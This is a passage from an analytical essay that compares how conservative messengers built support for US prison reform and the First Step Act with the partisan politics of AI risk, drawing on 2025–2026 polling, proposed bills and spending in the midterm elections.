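Pat Nolan took on that job. As a Republican legislator in California, he had helped to pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws. He then received a 33-month sentence for racketeering after an FBI sting, and Prison Fellowship hired him to run its policy work. Dagan and Teles, who first told this history in Washington Monthly (2012), write that he started with causes conservatives already cared about. Prison Fellowship campaigned for prisoners' religious freedom, and in 2000 Congress passed a law to protect it.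 The group then backed a law against rape in prison, which Congress passed unanimously in 2003. Its main Senate supporters were Ted Kennedy, a leading liberal, and Jeff Sessions, one of the most conservative Republicans. Nolan turned to help for released prisoners, a subject conservatives were less sure about, only after these successes.

Texas was the movement's best example. In 2005 the Republican speaker of the state House put Jerry Madden, a conservative, in charge of the committee on prisons and told him, "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." Madden worked with John Whitmire, a Democratic state senator, on a probation bill, which Governor Rick Perry vetoed. In 2007, analysts predicted that Texas would be 17,700 prison beds short by 2012, and the prison department asked for three new prisons. Madden and Whitmire instead proposed more addiction treatment, more halfway houses and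 a revised probation bill, and Perry agreed.

Levin (2015) told a congressional committee that the Texas incarceration rate had since fallen by more than 12% and the crime rate by more than 24%. These figures gave conservatives an answer to opponents who called them soft on crime. Crime was also falling in most of the country, however, so the figures do not prove that the reforms made Texas safer.

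A Republican oilman paid for Marc Levin's post at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. In December 2010 Levin launched Right on Crime, a campaign built around a statement of principles, which said conservatives "must also be tough on criminal justice spending" (NAFUSA's *Conservatives Post Statement of Principles on Crime* (2015)). The signatories were conservatives, including Newt Gingrich, the antitax activist Grover Norquist and Ed Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general. Nolan recruited many of the signatories. The American Civil Liberties Union, a mostly liberal group, sent someone to the launch and welcomed the campaign in *The New Politics of Criminal Justice Reform* (2010).

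Open alliances with liberals came later. In 2015 Koch Industries and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, were among the founding backers of the Coalition for Public Safety, which campaigned to reduce imprisonment. Americans for Prosperity, the Koch-backed group that had asked candidates to pledge opposition to climate laws that raised revenue, worked for the First Step Act and later promoted its results in *Celebrating three years of the First Step Act*. Backing from the same donors who had made climate action risky for Republicans made prison reform safer for the party.

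### Why conservatives listened

Dagan and Teles call the method identity vouching, a term they borrow from Dan Kahan and his colleagues. Committed partisans tend to ignore evidence that threatens their sense of who they are, but they become willing to consider it if a respected member of their own side certifies that the new position is compatible with that identity. The person vouching must be someone whose conservatism nobody doubts, which rules out a moderate who often works with the other party. That person does not need to know more about prisons than a liberal criminologist does.

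During Gingrich's 2012 presidential campaign, his rivals attacked him over his climate advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, but none of them used his statements on prisons, although he had called the justice system "broken". Meese and Norquist also supported prison reform, which protected him from such attacks. Bob Inglis had no similar allies when he proposed a carbon tax, and he lost his seat.

The arguments were conservative too. Norquist compared prisons with schools, where spending more money does not necessarily produce better results. Evangelicals talked about redemption. *Prison Break* calls this language "indigenous", according to a review in Reason. But Dagan and Teles acknowledged in 2012 that conservatives had largely overlooked race, although African Americans made up about 40% of prisoners, three times their share of the population.

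Liberals helped partly by staying in the background. A conservative who seems too close to them may lose the standing that makes an endorsement valuable, so Dagan and Teles advised liberals that they "sometimes gain more when they say less". Liberal groups still negotiated in private and agreed, for example, that the bill to help released prisoners would not mention funding for religious programmes.

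Teles lists four conditions that made conservatives easier to persuade:

1. Crime had fallen, and fewer voters named it as a leading concern.
2. Republican activists had become more hostile to government in general, which made it harder to exempt prisons.
3. Republican states were cutting their budgets, especially after the 2008 recession.
4. Evangelical organizations had taken up the cause of prisoners.

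Another condition in the 2015 paper is that no core group in the party had much to lose. Prosecutors and prison guards' unions had an interest in long sentences, but Republican leaders did not depend on them as they did on gun owners or small businesses. Climate policy did not meet this condition. When some evangelicals tried to win over conservatives by calling environmental protection "creation care", the main conservative evangelical leaders stopped them because they foresaw a split with energy companies. On Dagan and Teles's account, better-chosen messengers would probably not have been enough to change Republicans' minds on climate.

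### The First Step Act in Congress

Teles expected Donald Trump to make federal reform harder. Trump had campaigned as the "Law and Order candidate", and congressional Republicans had blocked a similar bill under Barack Obama. Trump's first attorney general was Sessions, who had helped pass the prison rape law but strongly opposed shorter sentences.

Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, changed the president's mind. Within weeks of the inauguration, Kushner, whose father had served 14 months in prison, told the senators working on reform that he supported them. Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that he lobbied reluctant Republicans and called conservative commentators who might have attacked the bill. Advocates also recruited celebrities such as Kim Kardashian West, whose support led Trump to think the bill would bring him good publicity.

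The House passed a first version in May 2018 by 360 votes to 59, according to The Blaze's *Prison reform effort backed by Trump, Kushner hits Senate wall* (2018). It covered prison conditions and early release. Kushner had started with these measures because conservatives found them easier to accept, but two senior senators, the Republican Charles Grassley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, also wanted shorter sentences. The Senate version cut the life term for some people with a third drug conviction to 25 years. It also let about 2,600 people with old crack cocaine sentences ask for a reduction (Truthdig's *Trump Says He’s Eager to Sign Bipartisan Criminal Justice Bill*).

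To win conservative votes, negotiators gave up much of what reformers had wanted for people already in prison. An earlier bipartisan bill would have applied several sentencing cuts to these prisoners. The First Step Act's main cuts, except for the crack cocaine provision, applied only to people sentenced after it became law. Negotiators also lengthened the list of offences that barred prisoners from earning early release.

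The first concession still has consequences. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that people sentenced under the older laws cannot seek compassionate release on the grounds that penalties are now lower. *A freed man faces life back in prison* (Whitehurst, 2026) reports on Patrick Dewayne Smith, whom a judge released in 2024 after 13 years in prison for a nonviolent drug conviction. Smith may now have to return to prison for life.

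Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, was reluctant to hold a vote on a bill that would unite Democrats and divide his own party. He asked for Trump's endorsement and 65 supporters. Trump endorsed the bill in November, and in December he urged McConnell on Twitter to "go for it". Several prominent conservatives, including Ted Cruz, then backed it.

On 18 December the Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 12, a count Grassley repeated on the Senate floor the next day (*First Step Act*, 2018). All 12 opponents were Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Senate approves bipartisan criminal justice overhaul*, 2018), so roughly three-quarters of the party's senators voted for it. The House agreed by 358 to 36, and Trump signed the Act on 21 December.

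Democrats had wanted the policy for years and had little reason to vote against it, although Frances Lee's research would lead us to expect them to deny a Republican president this victory. Republicans could now support it without giving Obama a success. The same idea failed under Obama and passed under Trump, which suggests that the sponsor's party mattered a great deal. But the bill that passed was also narrower, which may explain part of the difference.

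### Results since 2018

The Act lets eligible prisoners earn credits toward early release or a transfer to a halfway house or home confinement. In *First Step Act*, Bhati (2024) studied 44,673 people released under the law between 2020 and January 2024.

| People leaving federal prison | Share rearrested or returned to prison |
|---|---|
| Released under the Act | 9.7% |
| Released before the Act, with similar risk and time since release (estimate) | 21.5% |
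| Everyone released in 2019 | 44.8% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and it shows a rate about 55% lower under the Act. Bhati warns against crediting the Act with the whole difference. The pandemic disrupted policing and the courts while many of these people were being tracked, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the official risk scores did not capture. Only about 54% of those released under the Act had completed a programme designed to reduce reoffending.

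GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, adds that prisoners can earn credits without taking part in any programme. It also found that the Bureau of Prisons often failed to apply credits toward halfway houses and home confinement. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the Bureau had not applied all the credits for 21,190 (71%) of the 29,934 people who became eligible between March and December 2024.

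Even if carried out perfectly, the Act would do little to reduce the total number of American prisoners. When it passed, fewer than one in ten prisoners were in federal custody, according to Democracy Now!'s *Congress Touts First Step Act as Criminal Justice Victory* (2018).

### The coalition after 2020

Murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020. That summer, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, some activists on the left called for defunding the police or abolishing prisons. Levin, writing in Washington Monthly (2026), thinks these demands helped opponents portray even modest reforms as extreme.

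Republican politicians soon spoke less in favor of the Act. The New York Times reported that Senator Tom Cotton, who had tried to stop it in 2018, blamed it without evidence for the rise in violent crime, and that a follow-up bill from the Democrat Cory Booker stalled. Trump stopped talking about it because he believed it had won him few Black voters, according to a Politico report summarized by NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies.

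When Ron DeSantis ran against Trump, he called the Act a "jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it, although he had voted for the first House version as a congressman (The Marshall Project (2023)). Mike Pence wanted to "rethink" it. Weigel (2023), in *Donald Trump used to brag about the First Step Act*, notes that when Fox News asked Trump about sentencing reform, he talked about executing drug dealers. Trump still won the nomination easily despite having signed the Act, but few Republicans could count on such loyal voters.

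Some conservatives continued to support prison reform but changed their emphasis. Ja'Ron Smith (2024), who had worked in Trump's White House, told senators that he and others had responded to rising crime by forming a coalition with right-of-centre and police groups. The coalition presented reform as a way to reduce crime.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Levin reports that homicides fell by 21% in 2025 and that Arkansas, Oklahoma and other conservative states passed new reforms. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws, 28% of them in Republican-led states and 58% in Democratic-led ones. Vera campaigns for reform, and its count weights minor and major laws equally. The report also records that Iowa, Kansas and Missouri passed sentencing laws that will increase their prison populations.

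Federal policy is mixed. *Criminal Justice Reform Didn’t End* (Ofer, 2026) describes a sharp turn toward punishment in Washington. Yet the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up an office in September to carry out the First Step Act, and new rules let thousands of prisoners start earning credits sooner (IANS, *US expands prision time credits for foreign sentences*, 2026). Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Booker are sponsoring a bill to ease supervision after release. But *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas* (Faria, 2026) calls for a national movement to undo the past decade's reforms.

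### Did the messengers matter?

A rival explanation is that falling crime and the cost of prisons changed Republican policy, and that Right on Crime supplied the justification afterwards. Texas offers some support for this. The speaker's instruction to Madden was about money and came five years before Right on Crime existed. Party competition had also weakened in Texas, and once Republicans controlled the state, they no longer needed to look tougher than Democrats. New York released some prisoners early when its budget tightened after the 2001 recession, without any national campaign by conservatives.

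The political scientist Marie Gottschalk doubts that Republicans were ever serious about prison reform. She thinks emptying prisons properly would require more spending on education and health care for former prisoners, and that politicians who mainly want to save money are unlikely to provide it.

Dagan and Teles reply that Texas expected a large surplus in 2007, so a budget crisis cannot explain its decision. But their 2015 paper cites a newspaper report that legislators had already committed much of that year's extra money, and a state can want to avoid the cost of three prisons even when it has money. The timing of the fall in crime supports them better. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, yet most Republicans went on defending long sentences for over a decade. Lower crime made it less risky for conservatives to change their position, but somebody still had to persuade them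 to do so.

Events after 2020 are evidence against giving the messengers too much credit. Levin and many of his allies kept making their case, but Republican politicians became much less willing to repeat it once voters were worried about crime again. Levin writes that reform is more likely when crime is falling. Conservatives' vouching for reform seems to have worked while voters paid little attention to the subject, but to have given politicians limited protection once opponents could win votes by attacking reform.

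Dagan and Teles also relied heavily on interviews with people who had run the campaign and had an interest in believing it mattered. They had no comparison group of Republican states with similar budgets and crime rates but no conservative advocates. Because they studied activists and legislators rather than voters, their account is much better evidence of how a party's politicians can change position than of how its supporters do.

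## Who speaks for AI risk in American politics, and how far opinion has divided

Unlike prison reform, efforts to reduce AI risk have not gained a Republican president's support. In September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Donald Trump as fully committed to building faster, and Democrats as agreed that the matter was urgent but divided over what to do.

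The most far-reaching proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

Other Democrats want less. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan Senate committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, called his members together to discuss what to do. Barack Obama privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority, but newspapers soon reported his advice, so voters could take it as a party cue.

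Several Republicans have raised the same worries. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating what he calls AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights for his state in December 2025 and opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, although his proposals dealt mainly with consumers, children and data centres. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader and the most powerful of the group, has the narrowest plan. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, want companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

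AI risk therefore has more Republican advocates than climate change had when Gore's film came out, if we count everyone who wants some kind of safeguard. But they don't agree on a policy, and the president has contradicted the boldest of them.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, spoke from the same stage in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. The institute is also behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding AI companies accountable.

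Sanders told the audience, "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue. It is not a conservative issue." He criticized Congress under both parties, but he also called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A Republican who saw only that remark on the news could reasonably have thought the event was an attack on their president.

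Bannon spoke next and agreed with Sanders about the power of technology companies. He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology immediately, and deal with regulation at home afterwards.

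This was a weaker consensus cue than the one Gingrich and Pelosi, both leading figures in their parties, gave in 2008. Sanders is not formally a Democrat, Bannon holds no office, and both are known for attacking their own side's leaders. Voters could learn from the event that people on both the left and the right worry about AI, but not that either party had adopted a position.

### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

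Trump accepted a limited form of oversight on 2 June, when he signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a review of security risks, the Star-Telegram reported. After the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" while speaking in Ireland on 13 September, and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

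His tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he conceded that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

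Trump's language changed more than his policy did. He had asked for voluntary reviews in June, and in November he still opposed strong rules. The new language could still affect voters, because a Republican who favours safety tests can now quote the president in support of guardrails, although opponents of the tests can quote him too.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that if companies think AI is moving too fast, they should slow down themselves. Many of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspect the largest companies of using safety warnings to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. He added that he would recall the House to vote on regulation "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the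 AI companies.

Neither man denied that AI could be dangerous. Their objections were about who should act and whether Congress knew enough to write the rules. These objections resemble the British Conservatives' objections to climate policy more than Republican doubts about climate science. Trump's "hoax" remark is the main exception.

### Party support for the main bills

In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the two plans Basu described in September.

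| Proposal | Backers | Distinctive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Pauses advanced AI development, with prison terms for violators |
| Testing and reporting plan | Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Creates a regulator but sets no binding federal safety standards |
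| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Includes one Republican | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of the three bills that Transformer described had become law by 4 December. The only plan in the table with a senior Republican sponsor is one of the mildest. Like climate advocates after 2010, supporters of the other plans can find Republicans to speak in general terms but few to sponsor a bill. Basu thought that even a narrow bipartisan measure might not survive Trump's veto.

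### Four kinds of opinion about AI

Voters can worry about AI, distrust the companies that make it, support particular rules and want development to slow down, all to different degrees. A poll that measures only one of these attitudes can mislead readers about how far the parties have divided.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) has the best long-term record of worry about AI. Newer figures appear in *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026).

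| View | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
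| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| It is extremely or very important that the United States leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 points |

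All these gaps are far smaller than the parties' current 54-point gap on whether global warming has begun. At least a third of Republicans take the more cautious view in every row except the last, and at least half do in five of those six rows.

### Worry about AI

The near-tie that Anderson and Bishop found came after years in which Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats, up from only 31% of Democrats in 2021. The 2025 near-tie may therefore be temporary, with a new gap opening as Democrats become the more worried party.

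The 2026 polls are consistent with this, but their questions differed. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% of Americans did so in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute offered "totally neutral" as the middle answer, which only 19% chose. When many people choose the middle answer, there is less room for a gap in the other answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of all Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

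Trump can explain only part of the change. He returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI from the start, so Republicans who became less worried may have been following him. But Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president, so that rise cannot be a reaction against Trump's AI policy. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many people formed their first opinion of AI around then.

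Few voters have so far made AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll from late May and early June in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Trust in government, companies and parties

People's trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on who is president. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. By February 2026, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the American government's ability to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) described this as a shift from 2024. People can therefore support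 regulation in principle but distrust whichever administration would carry it out.

Opinions of some AI companies have begun to divide by party. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

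Anthropic lacked the wide partisan gap that it too should have had if Republicans automatically adopted Trump's view of a company. Many Republicans may not have heard about the quarrel. In Pew's February survey, only 6% of Americans used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, while 44% used ChatGPT. Or Republicans and Democrats may both have liked what Anthropic did. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

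Republicans may also be losing trust in the companies that make and use AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting.

Neither party has clearly won the public's confidence on AI. Polls released within a month of each other in autumn 2026 gave different answers:

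| Poll | Prefer Democrats on AI | Prefer Republicans on AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, released 15 September | 40% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac, released 29 September | 42% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 23% | 21% |

Rothschild (2026) notes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the first of these polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) shows Democrats well ahead. Much of the difference from AP-NORC comes from the answer choices, since AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Even among party supporters, only about half thought their own party was better on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

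Many Republicans seem either not to know what Trump thinks about AI or to disagree with him. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Asked what Trump cared about most, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety, and the rest did not know. In Zaller's terms, the 58% who did not say innovation had not received the president's message, although he had called AI fears a hoax the day before the poll began.

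Those same Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%, compared with 80% to 10% among Democrats. They may hold this view because they have thought about AI, or because they don't yet know that it conflicts with what their president says.

### Support for particular rules

The AI Policy Institute found the smallest differences between the parties. Democrats and Republicans were 1 point apart on whether companies should wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it (84% and 83%), and 5 points apart on whether Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI (87% and 82%). More Republicans than Democrats favored limiting exports of AI technology to American adversaries (72% to 61%) and having the government test the most capable models for threats to national security (65% to 56%).

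The institute's survey included about 340 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, chance alone could produce a gap of 5 to 7 points on most questions, so many of these differences may not exist. Its three questions about human control also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The survey didn't tell respondents what the drawbacks of an off switch might be.

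Other questions in the survey asked people to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards, by 66% to 21%, to a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research had proved such systems safe. But they preferred that ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative, so no single figure should be taken as the public's view of Sanders and Casar's bill.

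Small changes in wording may also affect the partisan gap. The institute's report puts support for a formal review of models before release at 64% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans, while the Star-Telegram's article on the same survey puts it at 76% and 64%. The survey asked about reviews in more than one way, so the two accounts may refer to different questions. If so, the gap between the parties was 2 points with one wording and 12 with another.

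Some of these pollsters also want AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saying that "we need AI legislation now". In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), another advocacy group, asked 750 Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, and 41% chose mandatory government approval before release. The only other answer was "neither", so respondents could not choose lighter regulation. Navigator Research, another of the pollsters, works with progressive groups.

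Pollsters with no stake in AI regulation found similar agreement on the basic aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said protecting the public interest should be the priority in AI regulation. Partisan gaps of this size could persist for years without stopping a bill.

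The AI Policy Institute's age results are another reason to treat its exact figures with caution. It found 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those aged 65 and over more concerned than excited. In the same month, Pew found 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 65 and over more concerned than excited. Pew recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses, while the institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. Young people who sign up may be unusually comfortable with technology.

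### Willingness to slow down

The parties differ much more over the pace of AI. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast, the widest in the table above, although just over half of Republicans also said it is. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for example because China might not slow down too. Republicans care more about that competition. They are 20 points more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership in AI highly important.

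Most voters choose caution even when pollsters mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 about 80% of voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority said they would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

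Swartz reports that Republicans opposed regulation more than other voters did, but that more of them supported it than opposed it. When the company asked a similar question earlier, in March 2025, majorities in every party chose stricter rules. Republican support may have fallen between the two polls, or the different wording may explain the difference.

Cooperation with other countries divides the parties most consistently. In Fox News's May survey, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies, though only 19% of Republicans wanted to work entirely alone. Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about international cooperation. A treaty with China would need support from Republican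 voters who are already doubtful about coordinating with friendly countries.

### Opinion before and after September

The events of September made AI more prominent, but they don't seem to have changed many people's minds about regulation. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation rose by only 6 points, to 66%.

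Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* shows an even smaller change. The share of likely voters who thought the government needed to regulate AI was 61% in March and 64% in September, a difference that chance could explain. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

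These repeated results cover all voters together, so they cannot show whether the partisan gap grew. AP-NORC's 22-point gap might have resulted from Trump's attacks on the warnings earlier that month, or it might have been just as wide in the spring. Readers could tell only if pollsters published party figures for the same question asked before and after September.

The rise in attention itself matters because publicity can widen a partisan gap when leaders disagree, as in Zaller's model. Republicans who were unsure in September what Trump thought about AI will probably be surer by the next election.

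### Money and AI in the 2026 midterms

AI companies, their investors and their critics spent heavily on the congressional elections in November. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, at $72.3 million. Groups favouring stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of this, and those favouring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million.

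The main industry network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the largest network on the safety side. Both networks had separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that neither wanted to depend on one party.

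Public First's results nevertheless divided almost perfectly by party. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In one Florida district, Public First supported a Republican, Scott Singer, against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, and Moskowitz won.

These results are weak evidence on whether voters reward Republicans for taking AI risk seriously. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026, so Republicans in competitive districts were likely to lose whatever they said about AI. That swing may also explain why Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage identifies, since all three of its candidates were Republicans.

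Mike Rogers also lost in Michigan. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, spent about $1 million to help him, although in September he had called for slower AI development. A donor might reasonably have thought a Republican Senate majority mattered more than one candidate's views on AI.

AI did matter to voters, at least when pollsters asked about it directly. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, and data centres were the more immediate one for many people. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. This opposition is often about electricity bills, water or noise, and doesn't necessarily come from fear that humans will lose control of AI. It unites Trump's populist supporters with progressives, who agree on little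 else about technology.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrated on defeating candidates. Every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts 11 victories, but this counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans, and the strong year for Democrats probably explains many of those defeats.

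The newer groups' purpose may matter more than their record. Public First wants both parties to take responsibility for AI safety, whereas Gage describes the newer groups as wanting to make the AI industry's money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. For them, a partisan division over AI would be a way to win elections. Their money came from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead one of them, Tomorrow Together.

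## Would relying on one party's politicians divide opinion on AI risk?

The groups that want to make AI a winning issue for Democrats are ignoring a warning that other AI safety advocates take from climate change. According to this warning, a movement that recruits mainly one party's politicians will gain attention but lose the other party's voters. It depends on six premises:

1. Party does not yet determine what people think about AI risk.
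2. Voters will take cues from politicians on the subject.
3. Out-party cues repel people.
4. The recruited politicians would dominate news coverage of AI risk.
5. The other party's leaders would oppose them.
6. The resulting division would cost more than the added support gains.

The warning could still hold if either premise 3 or premise 5 were false, but not if both were. Even if Democratic advocates don't put Republican voters off directly, Republican leaders may react against them, and their voters may follow. If those leaders stay quiet, a direct backlash among Republican voters could still create a partisan gap.

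### Does party already shape views of AI risk?

Republicans and Democrats still see similar dangers in AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Many people also see little difference between the parties on the subject. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled issues better than Trump, 22% of each party's supporters said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, compared with only 6% or 7% on immigration.

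The parties differ more on whether the government should do more to regulate AI than on whether AI will affect the country badly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, while 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

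Most people in that survey had answered the same questions roughly four months earlier. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means the first answer didn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicted the second perfectly. Many people therefore lean one way but don't have a settled opinion.

Beliefs about AI's effect on the economy may be more partisan. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. Respondents' beliefs about whether AI would help or replace workers already tended to match their party preferences, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit this. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold for the danger of losing control of AI than for regulation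 or jobs.

### Would voters follow politicians?

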